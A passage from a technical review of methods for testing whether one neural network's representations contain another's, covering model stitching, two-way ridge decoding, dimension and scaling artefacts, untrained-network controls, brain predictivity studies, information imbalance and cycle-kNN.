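3. **Use an untrained source.** *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also suggests this as a way to measure unwanted learning by the stitcher. The untrained network should have the source's shape and receive the same images, since the result depends heavily on how easy the classes are to separate.
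4. **Stitch networks of equal size.** Pairs that differ only in their starting weights show how large a penalty to expect when nothing important differs. Both sizes need their own pairs, because Csiszárik and colleagues found that wider ResNets stitched to each other better than narrow ones did.
5. **Replace the source with random clusters.** The clusters should be about as easy to classify as the source's own activations. If they stitch just as well, the source's success is evidence only that it separates the classes.
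6. **Change how the stitcher learns.** The favoured direction should be the same with task loss matching and with direct matching or functional latent alignment. It is also worth checking whether the stitched activations are within the receiver's normal range, and repeating the training from several starting points.
7. **Break the link between cues.** Use invariance-aware stitching, or test the hybrid on images in which cues that usually occur together, such as colour and shape, point to different classes. A source that lacks the receiver's cue should then fail, even if it separates the training classes perfectly.

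## Linear decoding in both directions

A linear decoding test is harder to pass with random clusters than a stitching test, because a source that only separates the classes scores well only if class accounts for most of the receiver's activity. But decoding scores also depend on how many neurons each network has and how much each neuron varies, and either factor can make decoding score higher in one direction even when neither network contains the other.

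### The procedure

A two-way test goes like this:

1. Give both networks the same inputs and record one layer of each. Let $X$ be the source's activations and $Y$ the receiver's, with one row per input and every column centred on zero.
2. Divide the inputs into five parts and set one aside.
3. On the other four parts, find the weights $W$ that minimise $\lVert Y - XW \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2$.
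4. Predict the receiver's activations on the part set aside, and compute $R^2$.
5. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, and average the five scores.
6. Swap the source and the receiver and go through steps 3 to 5 again with the same split.

The term with $\lambda$ makes this ridge regression. It penalises large weights, so the fit depends less on chance features of the training sample. The experimenter must choose $\lambda$ without using the inputs set aside for testing, usually by dividing the training inputs again and keeping the value that predicts best on the part left out of the fit. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) chose among five values between 0.01 and 100 in this way in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. The same procedure works for any two networks that accept the same inputs, including the residual streams of two language models.

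A badly chosen penalty can distort the comparison. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, decoded the positions of objects in drawn scenes from an untrained vision transformer. The $R^2$ was 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 when they tuned the penalty by cross-validation. Neurons that vary little need large weights, so a fixed penalty affects them most. Using one $\lambda$ for both directions could therefore favour whichever source has the larger activations.

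Researchers also differ in how they combine the scores of the receiver's neurons. Some take the mean, Han and colleagues take the median, and Kutluozen and colleagues in effect weight each neuron by its variance. In the nested toy classifiers, the small network's scores on the large one's three neurons are 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 2/3 but their median is 1, so someone who reported medians would find no asymmetry between the networks.

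### Asymmetry from dimension alone

Suppose a wide network has 500 neurons, a narrow one has 50, and every neuron in both is independent noise. With $n$ inputs, $p$ source neurons and no ridge penalty, the expected score on the inputs used for the fit is

$$R^2_{\text{in-sample}} \approx \frac{p}{n-1}$$

With 1,000 inputs, decoding from wide to narrow scores about 0.50 and decoding from narrow to wide scores about 0.05. These scores look strongly asymmetric even though the two networks have nothing in common.

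On fresh inputs, the best achievable score is zero in both directions, and regression without a penalty scores below zero. If the noise is Gaussian, the wide source scores about −1.0 and the narrow one about −0.05, because the fitted weights are noise and the wide source has ten times as many. Held-out scoring alone therefore replaces a bias towards the wide source with a bias against it. A well-tuned ridge penalty shrinks the weights and brings both scores close to zero.

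Dimension still matters when the networks do share something and there are plenty of inputs. To see why, suppose the experimenter whitens both representations, which means rotating and rescaling each one until its directions are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. One can then pair up directions in network $A$ with directions in network $B$ so that each direction correlates only with its partner. If the correlations are $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_k$ and the networks have $d_A$ and $d_B$ dimensions, the scores are

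$$R^2(A \to B) = \frac{\rho_1^2 + \dots + \rho_k^2}{d_B} \qquad R^2(B \to A) = \frac{\rho_1^2 + \dots + \rho_k^2}{d_A}$$

The two scores have the same numerator, so their ratio depends only on the number of dimensions in each network. If the networks with 500 and 50 dimensions share 50 dimensions, wide → narrow scores 1 and narrow → wide scores 0.1. If they share only five, the scores are 0.1 and 0.01. The wide → narrow score is ten times higher in both cases. For the same reason, every four-neuron network in the earlier table of factors predicted the two-neuron network exactly twice as well as the two-neuron network predicted it.

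Real activations are rarely white, so the ratio also depends on which directions have the most variance. We should still expect the wide → narrow score to be higher by default, so how close it comes to 1 is more informative than whether it is higher.

### What an untrained network can predict

Some of a wide network's advantage is real, in the sense that it also appears on fresh inputs, and yet has nothing to do with what the network learned. The earlier example of coin flips shows how this can happen. If $a$ and $b$ are each +1 or −1, no weighted sum of them predicts their product $ab$. Now add a neuron that outputs $a + b$ when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the standard "ReLU" function. Then

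$$ab = 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b) - a - b - 1$$

and linear regression predicts the product perfectly. Nobody had to train the extra neuron. A wide layer with random weights contains thousands of neurons of this sort, each computing a different nonlinear mixture of the inputs, and regression can choose the combination that suits the target.

Kutluozen and colleagues draw on a classical result that, for a broad class of smooth targets, a linear map from enough random features can predict the target as accurately as one likes. In their simulation, the targets were two numbers that determined the network's input, and an untrained network with about 100 neurons already predicted them almost perfectly. Held-out scoring can't remove this advantage because the predictions are also accurate on held-out data. To find out how much of a score is due to training, one has to run the same test with an untrained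 source.

### Language models, reading times and brain scans

Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, used this control to recheck earlier findings that larger language models' activations predicted human reading times and brain activity better than smaller models' did. Some researchers took such results as a sign that better language models process sentences more like people do, but a larger model also gives the regression more predictors.

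Lin and colleagues first repeated the finding with 25 models from five families, whose final layers had between 768 and 9,216 neurons. They tested the models' predictions on one dataset of word-by-word reading times from people reading at their own pace, two of readers' eye movements, and two of brain activity measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Larger models made significantly better predictions on three of the five datasets.

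They then tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many points in training, including the random starting weights. They tested four depths on each of the five datasets, which gave 20 comparisons. The untrained models also predicted people better as they got larger, at every depth on four datasets and at one depth on the fifth. Trained models generally did better than untrained ones of the same shape, but this advantage shrank significantly with size in 14 of the 20 comparisons. On three datasets it fell to zero at a few billion parameters.

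Lin and colleagues found that almost every score was below the best that noisy human data allow, on the two datasets with a published estimate of that limit, so training probably still had room to help large models. Overfitting is also a concern. Even the smallest Pythia model has 512 neurons per layer, while one of the fMRI datasets had about 300 training sentences per person or fewer, so unpenalised regression could fit the training data perfectly. However, the scores come from data not used to fit the regression, and ridge regression gave the same pattern.

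Lin and colleagues suggest that language models and people may process sentences in substantially different ways, and that the difference grows with model size. Their results show that a large model's score is evidence about what it learned only if an untrained model scores lower. Large models may still learn something that people share, because trained and untrained networks can get the same score by predicting different parts of the data. One could test this by predicting the data from both networks' activations together and checking whether the trained network's activations improve the prediction over the untrained network's alone.

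Besides the effect of having many predictors, the control also removes effects of the input, because an untrained transformer's activations still depend on the words it receives and their positions. On one of the fMRI datasets, the position and length of each sentence alone predicted brain activity about as well as several of the smallest untrained models did. Another option is to hold the number of predictors fixed. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which AlKhamissi and colleagues selected a fixed set of units from each model and found no trend with model size.

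The study tested only model → human, so it did not measure an asymmetry between directions. It suggests that a large → small test between two networks needs a second run with an untrained large network as the source. If the trained and untrained sources score about the same, the result is no evidence that training put the small network's concepts into the large one.

### The effect of scale

A single neuron with a large variance can change the score substantially. Let the small network have neurons $a$ and $b$, and the large network $a$, $b$ and $10c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent and each have variance 1. The neuron $10c$ then has variance 100. The small network predicts 2 of the large network's 102 units of variance, so the variance-weighted small → large score is 2/102, or about 0.02. If the experimenter first standardises every neuron to variance 1, the score is 2/3. The large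 → small score is 1 in both cases.

Both versions have flaws. Weighting by variance lets the most variable neuron dominate, even if the network's later layers ignore it. Standardising gives a neuron that barely varies as much influence as one that varies a lot, and it counts duplicates separately. If the large network had ten copies of $c$ alongside $a$ and $b$, the standardised score would fall from 2/3 to 1/6, although the network would have no more information. Whitening counts each direction once, but it amplifies directions that are mostly noise. Anyone who reports a small → large score should therefore say how they scaled the receiver, and preferably report the score under more than one scaling.

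### Recurrent networks trained to be different

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, encountered the scale problem while training networks to differ from each other. Recurrent networks process a sequence by feeding their activity back into themselves at each step. Neuroscientists use them to suggest how a brain might do a task, but training networks on the same task tends to produce the same solution. Qian and Pehlevan wanted alternatives, so they trained a reference network normally, then a second one with a penalty for similarity to the first.

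The obvious penalties, on the reference → penalised score or on CKA, would have been easy to satisfy without giving up the reference solution. A network can run that solution in one part of its activity and fill the rest with strong signals unrelated to the task. In the earlier example, replacing $10c$ with $100c$ would lower the small → large score from 0.02 to 0.0002 without removing $a$ or $b$. In the same way, the penalised network could push either measure arbitrarily close to zero while still containing the whole reference solution.

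Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalised the opposite direction, in which a linear regression predicts the reference network's activity from the penalised network's. Extra signals in the penalised network don't lower this score, because the regression can ignore them. The score falls only if the penalised network stops encoding the reference network's activity in a form that a linear map can recover. They also left out the part of the activity that directly drives the output, since any network that solves the task has to share it.

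In one task, the network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a cue that specifies which stream to add up. Forty ordinary networks with different starting weights all predicted one another well. They all kept the running total by moving along a line of nearly stable states. The penalised networks were much worse at predicting the ordinary ones and much harder to predict from them. They kept the total in oscillating activity instead, and their linear code for the stream they had to ignore became unreliable.

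Both kinds of network could do the task, so both had the information it required. Low linear scores in both directions could therefore mean that the networks held the same task-relevant information in different forms. A low reference → penalised score may only reflect added noise, whereas a low penalised → reference score means that the penalised network has no linear copy of some of the reference network's activity.

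### Linear networks with the same function

Braun and colleagues worked out every possible solution for a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It has two layers and no nonlinear functions, so the hidden activity is $H = W_1X$ and the output is $W_2H$. In this part of the paper the inputs are columns rather than rows. Even this network can reach the lowest possible error in many ways. In its most general form, the hidden activity on the training inputs is

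$$H = \underbrace{Q\sqrt{S}\,V^\top X}_{\text{relevant to the task}} + \underbrace{\Gamma_1 P_i X}_{\text{irrelevant to the task}}$$

The task determines $S$ and $V$. The matrix $Q$ can mix the relevant signals in almost any way, and $\Gamma_1$ adds features of the input that the task doesn't need, which the output weights then cancel. Braun and colleagues show how much freedom this leaves by choosing a perfect solution in which the hidden representations of the training items form the shape of an elephant.

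At the other extreme is the solution with the smallest weights. Its hidden layer has no irrelevant part, and its relevant part is fixed apart from a rotation or reflection. The equations make it possible to work out $R^2$ between the two types:

- **General → smallest-weight** is always 1. Every perfect solution lets the output layer recover the relevant signals linearly, and the smallest-weight network contains only those.
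- **Smallest-weight → general** is the relevant share of the general network's variance, if the relevant and irrelevant signals are uncorrelated. If the irrelevant part has nine times the variance of the relevant part, the score is 0.1.
- **Smallest-weight → smallest-weight** is 1 in both directions, because the two networks differ only by a rotation or reflection.

All these networks give the same outputs on the training inputs. The differences in $R^2$ come only from the type of solution.

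The asymmetry correctly shows that the general network contains more information than the smallest-weight one. Concluding that the general network also uses more concepts would be wrong, because it cancels the extra signals before they reach the output.

Braun and colleagues also find that robustness to noise in the weights confines a network to the task-specific representations, whereas robustness to noisy inputs and low error on new data do not. High scores in both directions between independently trained networks may therefore reflect a shared pressure towards such representations, as well as a shared function.

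### Identifying a known network

In an earlier study, Han and colleagues tested whether linear decoding could identify the correct network when it was among the candidates. Neuroscientists rank artificial networks by how well they predict recordings from the visual cortex, but Han and colleagues found that very different architectures scored almost the same. In three of the four visual areas they examined, the standard deviation across models was below 0.03. To find out whether the method was at fault, they replaced the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew.

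The researchers used six architectures, including convolutional networks, a transformer and a recurrent network called CORnet-S. Each took a turn as the receiver, and the matching source was usually the same architecture trained from different starting weights. The researchers gave the networks 3,200 pictures of synthetic objects and sampled 3,000 neurons from each receiver layer. The matching architecture had the highest median score for most layers, but a different architecture did better for several layers in three of the receivers. Someone relying on the scores could have mistaken ResNet-18 for a recurrent network.

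CKA identified the right architecture for each receiver tested, though some of the wrong ones came close. *Only Brains Align with Brains*, a later paper, notes that other researchers have since found that the brain rankings aren't robust and don't distinguish well between models. It proposes examining how each brain region relates to all the others instead of relying on a single score.

These results are about architecture, and different architectures trained on the same photographs may well learn similar concepts. But the results are still a reason not to read much into small differences in $R^2$, which many directional comparisons depend on.

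### Forward and reverse predictivity in the brain

The rankings of brain models use only one direction, model → brain. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) also measured how well neurons in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, predict the units of an artificial network. They call model → brain "forward" predictivity and brain → model "reverse" predictivity.

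Models that explained about half of the variance in the neurons often had units whose responses couldn't be predicted from the neurons. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes the images as 1,320 natural or realistic pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, and 300 more in other styles, such as outlines and drawings.

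Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from another's equally well in both directions. They take this as confirmation that the asymmetry between models and brains reflects a real mismatch. But if two recordings have about the same number of independent dimensions, the formula for whitened representations gives nearly equal scores both ways, however little the monkeys share. In that case, symmetry between monkeys can't rule out a difference in dimension as the cause of the asymmetry with models. Comparing how high the scores are would be more informative. If one monkey's neurons predicted another monkey's much better than they predicted an equally large sample of model units, a difference in dimension would be a poor explanation.

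Muzellec and Kar's other evidence suggests that the gap reflects more than the number of units. The "common" units, which the neurons predict well, were relevant to behaviour and generalised across species, while the "unique" units, which the neurons don't predict well, lacked this alignment. They also found that reverse predictivity depends on the dimensionality of the model's features, its training objective and its robustness to images altered to fool it.

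*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) also argues for testing both directions, and offers a way to choose the decoder family. The decoders should come from the class of maps that can convert one animal's responses into another's, and a model should pass with those maps in both directions, as another animal would. For two artificial networks, the equivalent would be the simplest family of maps that works between two training runs of the same network.

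### Changing the asymmetry by changing the spectrum

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether how a network distributes its variance affects the asymmetry. They trained a 50-layer convolutional network, without labels, to match altered versions of the same photograph. In some runs they added a penalty that controlled how fast the variance falls from one principal component to the next. Principal components are the uncorrelated directions of a representation, ordered by variance. The share of variance in component $i$ is roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ concentrates the variance in fewer directions.

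The experimenters recorded from 168 sites in macaque inferior temporal cortex and averaged the responses over 50 showings of each of 3,200 images. Kostousov and colleagues ran ridge regression in both directions between the neurons and the model's units, with five-fold cross-validation. They averaged the scores over neurons or units, and the scores include a correction for the remaining noise in the recordings. The neurons explained 12% of the variance in the model's units without the penalty, and 29% in the group of models with the largest $\alpha$.

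To sum up the two directions in one number, Kostousov and colleagues use a composite score that Muzellec and Kar introduced. It is the harmonic mean of the forward and reverse scores:

$$\text{composite} = \frac{2\,R_{\text{fwd}}\,R_{\text{rev}}}{R_{\text{fwd}} + R_{\text{rev}}}$$

The composite score rose from about 20% to 31%. The paper describes the loss in model → brain prediction as modest, but the loss appears large when calculated from its own figures. A composite of 20% with a reverse score of 12% implies a forward score of about 60%, while a composite of 31% with a reverse score of 29% implies a forward score of about 33%. These estimates are rough because the figures are rounded, but a substantial part of the improved balance seems to have come from the model getting worse at predicting the brain.

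The composite score is useful for finding models that do reasonably well in both directions. But like CKA, it is symmetric, so it can't show whether one model's representations contain the other's. Forward and reverse scores of 60% and 12% give a composite of 20%, as do scores of 12% and 60%, or 20% and 20%.

Among the 20% of the model's units that the neurons predicted best, the largest values of $\alpha$ reversed the asymmetry, with 45% for brain → model and 37% for model → brain. The 45% is high partly because these units were selected by their reverse score. But all these models had the same architecture, images and basic objective, so how a network spreads its variance can still affect the asymmetry a lot. The penalty must also have changed something besides the spectrum, because the models it held near the original $\alpha$ had lower reverse scores than the model trained without it.

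### The reverse score of a linear probe

Kutluozen and colleagues apply the same idea to a single network, replacing the second network with a list of known properties of each input. Researchers often train a linear probe to predict some property, such as an object's position, from a network's activations, and conclude from a high score that the network represents it. Kutluozen and colleagues also run the regression backwards, from the properties to the activations. They call a network a "linear world model" of the properties if a linear map from the properties accounts for most of the variance in its representation.

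Their simulation starts with two random numbers, passes them through a fixed nonlinear function, and feeds the result to a network. Since the two numbers determine everything that happens afterwards, the right answer is clear. With 1,024 neurons, the scores were:

| Network | Representation → two numbers | Two numbers → representation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained, no penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.78 |
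| Trained, penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The untrained network is like the recoded case in the earlier table of factors. Its representation contains no information beyond the two numbers, but they linearly predict only a fifth of its variance because the rest comes from nonlinear recoding.

The reverse score also has a ceiling that depends on the network. A list of $r$ independent properties can account for at most $r$ directions, so the best possible score is the share of variance in the $r$ largest ones:

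$$R^2_{\text{rev}} \le C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the $i$th principal component and $d$ is the number of components. Dividing the reverse score by this ceiling makes networks with different spectra easier to compare.

To test real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with four people and two animals, whose positions gave 12 numbers to predict. A probe on DINOv3 recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.88. The reverse score was 0.18, against 0.02 for an untrained copy. In one of the two drawing styles, DINOv3 reached 35% of its ceiling and the untrained copy 5%. So training had made the positions much more prominent, but most of the variance in DINOv3's activations could not be predicted linearly from them. Standardising each neuron hardly changed the reverse scores. Whitening all 768 directions reduced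 DINOv3's reverse score to 0.01, close to the maximum that 12 numbers could reach after whitening, 12/768 or about 0.016.

From the smallest of the three DINOv3 networks to the largest, the probe's score rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the reverse score fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The positions were thus easier to recover from larger networks but accounted for a smaller share of the variance. One would expect both changes if large networks keep the small ones' information and add more, but also if they mostly add new functions of the same information, as the untrained network in the simulation did.

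A trained network doesn't always have a higher reverse score than an untrained one. On two standard sets of artificial images, the properties could be decoded better from trained networks than from untrained copies, but the trained networks had lower reverse scores. The untrained representations had most of their variance in a few directions, which put their ceilings close to 1. For some combinations of network and dataset, changing how the researchers encoded the properties changed which network scored higher.

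Kutluozen and colleagues also fitted the probe on scenes in one drawing style and tested it on the other. DINOv3's average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, and the untrained copy's fell from 0.51 to 0.23. DINOv3 still scored higher than the untrained copy, which suggests that its directions for position don't depend entirely on how the scenes look. A map between two networks could be tested the same way, by fitting it on photographs and scoring it on drawings.

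### What each direction can rule out

Assume that the experimenter scores on fresh inputs, tunes the penalty separately for each direction and has enough inputs for the fit to settle. The four possible results then support different conclusions about a large and a small network:

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Large → small near 1 | The small network has high-variance activity that the large one lacks | Whether the concepts are nested, rotated or recoded, and whether an untrained source would do as well |
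| Large → small well below 1 | The large network has a linear copy of all the small one's neurons | Whether the large network has the missing part in nonlinear form |
| Small → large near 1 | The large network has much variance beyond a linear copy of the small one | Whether it has extra concepts with little variance |
| Small → large well below 1 | The large network is only a linear rearrangement of the small one | Whether the rest is new information, recoded information or unused signals |

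The second row is the most useful for testing concept inclusion because it counts against the simple version of the idea, in which the large network has a copy of each of the small network's neurons. The large network's extra dimensions can't explain the failure, since a regression with enough data can ignore them.

The last row is the easiest to misread. A low small → large score is easy to get and fits almost any relationship in which the large network has more dimensions. If replacing the linear map with a more flexible decoder raises the score to 1 on fresh inputs, the large network's extra dimensions held nothing that the small network lacked. If the score stays low, we still don't know whether those dimensions held anything new.

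## Nearest-neighbour measures of which representation holds more

A small network may predict a large one poorly in a linear test only because the large one has recoded the same information nonlinearly. Nearest-neighbour measures reduce this problem because they compare which inputs lie close together in each representation, whether or not a linear map connects the two.

### Information imbalance

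Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, introduced the main measure of this kind, which they used to choose variables in datasets about epidemics and materials. It goes like this:

1. Record both networks' representations of the same $N$ inputs.
2. For each input, find its nearest neighbour in the source, $A$.
3. Rank all the other inputs by their distance from that input in the receiver, $B$, and note the neighbour's rank. The closest input has rank 1.
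4. Average these ranks over all inputs and multiply by $2/N$.

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle r^B \mid r^A = 1 \big\rangle$$

With 1,000 photographs, an average rank of 50 gives an information imbalance of 0.1. The score is about 1 if the two representations are unrelated, because the average rank is then about 500, and close to 0 if they have the same nearest neighbours. Lower scores mean better prediction, the opposite of $R^2$.

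The two directions together give four typical results:

- **Both near 0:** the representations have the same local structure.
- **Both near 1:** neither predicts the other.
- **Both in between and about equal:** they share some information, and each has some of its own.
- **$A \to B$ low and $B \to A$ high:** $A$ contains $B$'s information and more.

The nested toy classifiers fall into the last group. Objects that are close in height, width and colour are also close in height and width, so large → small gives a low score. Small → large gives a higher score because objects with the same height and width can have any colour.

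This test measures whether an input's nearest neighbour in one representation is also close to it in the other, so there is no map to train, no penalty to tune, and no stitcher that could learn the task from labels. But the score depends on the choice of distance, much as the other tests depend on the choice of decoder family. It also depends on having enough inputs for nearest neighbours to be close.

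A low score is stronger evidence than a high one. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, study an approximate lower bound,

$$\Delta(A \to B) \gtrsim 2e^{-D-1}$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between two distributions of distances in $B$: the one for pairs that coincide in $A$, and the one for all pairs. A score of 0.1 requires a $D$ of at least about 2 nats (2.9 bits), so $A$ must reveal a good deal about distances in $B$. A high score puts no upper limit on $D$.

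### Detecting direction when the answer is known

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, tested the measure on artificial data. They drew vectors $X$ of ten independent random numbers and calculated $Y = BX + \text{noise}$. They varied the rank of the matrix $B$ from 1 to 10 to control how many directions of $X$ survived in $Y$. With 2,500 points, $X$ predicted $Y$'s neighbours clearly better than $Y$ predicted $X$'s.

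They also computed CKA and neighbourhood overlap, the share of near neighbours that two representations have in common. Both tracked how much of $X$ survived, but they are symmetric, so they couldn't show that $X$ was more informative than $Y$. Directional $R^2$ would be a stronger baseline. For example, when $B$ has rank 1, $Y$ can linearly predict at most a tenth of $X$'s variance. Acevedo and colleagues left for future work whether linear maps and stitching show the same asymmetries as their measure.

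A second test compared a vector of independent random numbers with a shorter vector made up of only some of them, so the full vector clearly contained the shorter one. The measure showed the asymmetry when the full vector had 100 numbers, but the asymmetry became small when it had 100,000.

This is probably because a squared distance in a very high-dimensional space is a sum of many small terms. The squared distances in the full and shortened vectors therefore behave like two correlated normal variables, and correlation is the same in both directions. If the shortened vector keeps a tenth of the 100,000 numbers, this approximation gives a score of about 0.4 both ways with 2,500 points, which looks like partial overlap even though the full vector contains all of the shortened one.

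This probably affects trained networks less, because their activations tend to vary along far fewer directions than the networks have neurons. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* that networks' representations of molecules and materials had roughly 5 to 10 effective dimensions, depending on the dataset.

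### Does the larger network predict the smaller one better?

Acevedo and colleagues gave the same English text to two language models, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) and Llama3-8b (8 billion). They averaged each model's activations over the last 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared layers at the same relative depth. In the middle layers, the two models' activations predicted each other about equally well. In the second half of the layers, DeepSeek-V3's activations predicted Llama3-8b's far better than the reverse.

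One would expect this if the larger model contained the smaller one's information, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and they differ in more than size. The result also depends on comparing layers at matching depths. Within each model, late layers predicted early ones better than the reverse. When Acevedo and colleagues compared Llama3-8b's last layer with DeepSeek-V3's early layers, the smaller model became the better predictor.

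The depth effect is odd if the measure tracks containment, since a network computes its late layers from its early ones. The effect could still reflect containment, because a late layer's average over 20 tokens can include information from words earlier in the sentence. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that late layers combine meaning extracted in the middle of the network with the details about individual words needed to predict the next word.

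They also compared text with images, using photographs that each had five captions. DeepSeek-V3 read the captions, and vision networks processed the photographs. These networks included DINOv2 and iGPT, which learns to predict an image one pixel at a time.

*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) used 10,000 photographs to compare iGPT and a larger version of DINOv2 with two ImageNet classifiers, ConvNeXt and ViT. The table lists the larger network in each pair first. The scores for the captioned photographs are the lowest found across the vision network's layers, and the scores for the other pairs come from comparisons with DINOv2's late layers.

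| Larger and smaller network | Larger → smaller | Smaller → larger |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (captions), DINOv2 (photographs) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (captions), iGPT (photographs) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| DINOv2, ViT | 0.4 or lower | about 0.6 |
| DINOv2, ConvNeXt | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| iGPT, DINOv2 | up to 0.92 | 0.6 or lower |

The larger model was not always the better predictor. In the last row, DINOv2 predicted better than iGPT, although it has 1.14 billion parameters and iGPT has 1.36 billion. DINOv2 also had no clear advantage over ConvNeXt, despite having more than three times as many parameters. Mahaut and Baroni also compared different sizes within the DINOv3 and ViT families. Size had little effect on the overall pattern for DINOv3, and among the ViTs, the middle-sized model's later layers were the hardest to predict.

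The information a network keeps seems to explain these results better than its size does. Mahaut and Baroni measured how often an image's ten nearest neighbours resembled it in edge density, colour warmth or texture. The classifiers lost much of this low-level similarity in their late layers, while DINOv2 kept it and also grouped images by meaning. That could explain why ViT predicted DINOv2's late layers poorly, but Mahaut and Baroni didn't remove the low-level information to see whether the gap closed. ConvNeXt's tie with DINOv2 is harder to explain this way, because ConvNeXt also discards such information.

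The caption results are surprising because a photograph usually shows much more than its captions mention, so the image network might be expected to be the better predictor. One possible explanation is that people can describe the same scene in many ways, so the text representation may vary with wording that the photograph doesn't determine. This would raise the image → text score even if the language model represented no extra visual concepts.

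Asymmetry can appear even within a single network. In the later layers of DeepSeek-V3, representations of English sentences predicted those of their translations better than the reverse. In the middle layers, prediction was equally good in both directions.

### Performance, noise and untrained networks

Umar and colleagues compared small networks of the same shape trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, changing only whether the labels were all correct or some had been replaced at random. Narrow networks trained on noisy labels predicted those trained on correct labels slightly better than the reverse. The order switched in wider networks, and in very wide ones the two directions were about equal.

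The direction of the gap partly followed performance. Some label noise lowered the narrow MNIST networks' error on new images, so the networks with lower error also had the representations that better predicted the others. The narrow CIFAR-10 networks had the same kind of gap, but noise barely affected their error. A gap in information imbalance can therefore appear between networks that perform about equally well.

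Umar and colleagues also compared networks on MNIST using one with random, untrained weights. With enough neurons and data, it predicted a network trained on entirely random labels better than that network predicted it. A classifier fitted to the untrained network's activations was also more accurate, so in this case the more useful representation did predict the less useful one better. But the untrained network and the one trained on correct labels predicted each other about equally well, and their scores approached zero as the networks and the training set grew. A near-zero score for wide networks may therefore reflect structure that random weights preserve from the input, so experimenters need the untrained control here too.

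Edamadaka and colleagues used the measure on a much broader set of 59 models, most of which process molecules, materials or proteins. They took each model's last hidden layer and plotted both directional scores for every pair. They don't say how the better direction depends on the models' size or accuracy, so the study can't show whether strong models contain weak ones. On inorganic materials similar to those many of the models were trained on, the weak models' representations tended to be nearly unrelated to one another. This counts against a single ranking in which every model contains all those below it. A strong model could still contain several weak ones that had each learned something different.

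Almost all the models performed poorly on molecules unlike the training data, but their scores were close to zero in both directions, which means that their representations agreed. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a shared lack of information. Two models that registered little except the number of atoms in a molecule, for example, would give each molecule much the same neighbours, so scores near zero in both directions don't show that either representation holds much information.

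### Is language a reference point for other networks?

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, draw a larger conclusion from another directional measure, called cycle-kNN. They argue that networks trained on other kinds of data converge towards the structure of language. For a photograph with a caption, the measure works as follows:

1. Find the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model.
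2. Take the photographs that belong to those ten captions, and find each one's ten nearest neighbours in a vision network.
3. Count a success if the original photograph is in any of these lists.
4. Repeat for every photograph and report the share of successes.

Here the language model supplies the neighbours and the vision network checks them, so the direction is language → vision. (Zhang and colleagues write the arrow the other way round.) They tested 29 language models, 22 vision networks and 7 networks for point clouds, which describe objects as sets of points in three-dimensional space. Average scores were:

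| Networks | First → second | Second → first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, vision | 0.577 | 0.566 | 0.010 |
| Language, point clouds | 0.628 | 0.598 | 0.030 |
| Vision, point clouds | 0.720 | 0.674 | 0.046 |

The language–vision gap is small, about ten of the 1,024 image–text pairs in the test, but it favoured language in 530 of the 638 model pairings. In the caption experiment by Acevedo and colleagues, which used a different measure and dataset, text also predicted images better than images predicted text. There is probably some real asymmetry between the two kinds of representation.

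A cycle-kNN gap is hard to interpret. Two inputs $i$ and $j$ match if $j$ is one of $i$'s neighbours in the language model and $i$ is one of $j$'s neighbours in the vision network. Starting from $j$ and going the other way retraces the same match, so for any two layers, both directions have exactly the same matches. One score counts how many different inputs appear as $i$, and the other counts those that appear as $j$.

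The paper's appendix illustrates this with six inputs, each with two neighbours. There are six matches in either direction, but they involve five different inputs at one end and three at the other, so the scores are 5/6 and 3/6.

A gap between two layers therefore shows that the matches are spread more evenly in one layer than in the other, not that there are more of them. This can happen if a few captions, perhaps generic ones such as "a view of the town", are near neighbours of many others. That would favour language → vision even if the language model held no more information. Zhang and colleagues report the best score over all pairs of layers, so the scores for the two directions might also come from different layers.

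With only one neighbour per input, an input can't take part in several matches, so the scores must be equal. Zhang and colleagues prove this, but they also report that the gap has the same sign for every number of neighbours they tried from 1 to 50, which can't be right for 1, where the gap is zero.

They attribute the gap to density. They found that language representations were among the most compact, measured by the average distance between inputs, and their synthetic tests showed that a difference in density is enough to produce a gap. This weakens the case that language is special. However, uneven clustering must matter more than overall compactness, because the average distance can change without affecting the cycle-kNN score. Suppose someone added a neuron with the same constant value for every input to a normalised representation, then normalised it again. All distances would shrink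 by the same factor, but every input would keep the same neighbours, so the score wouldn't change.

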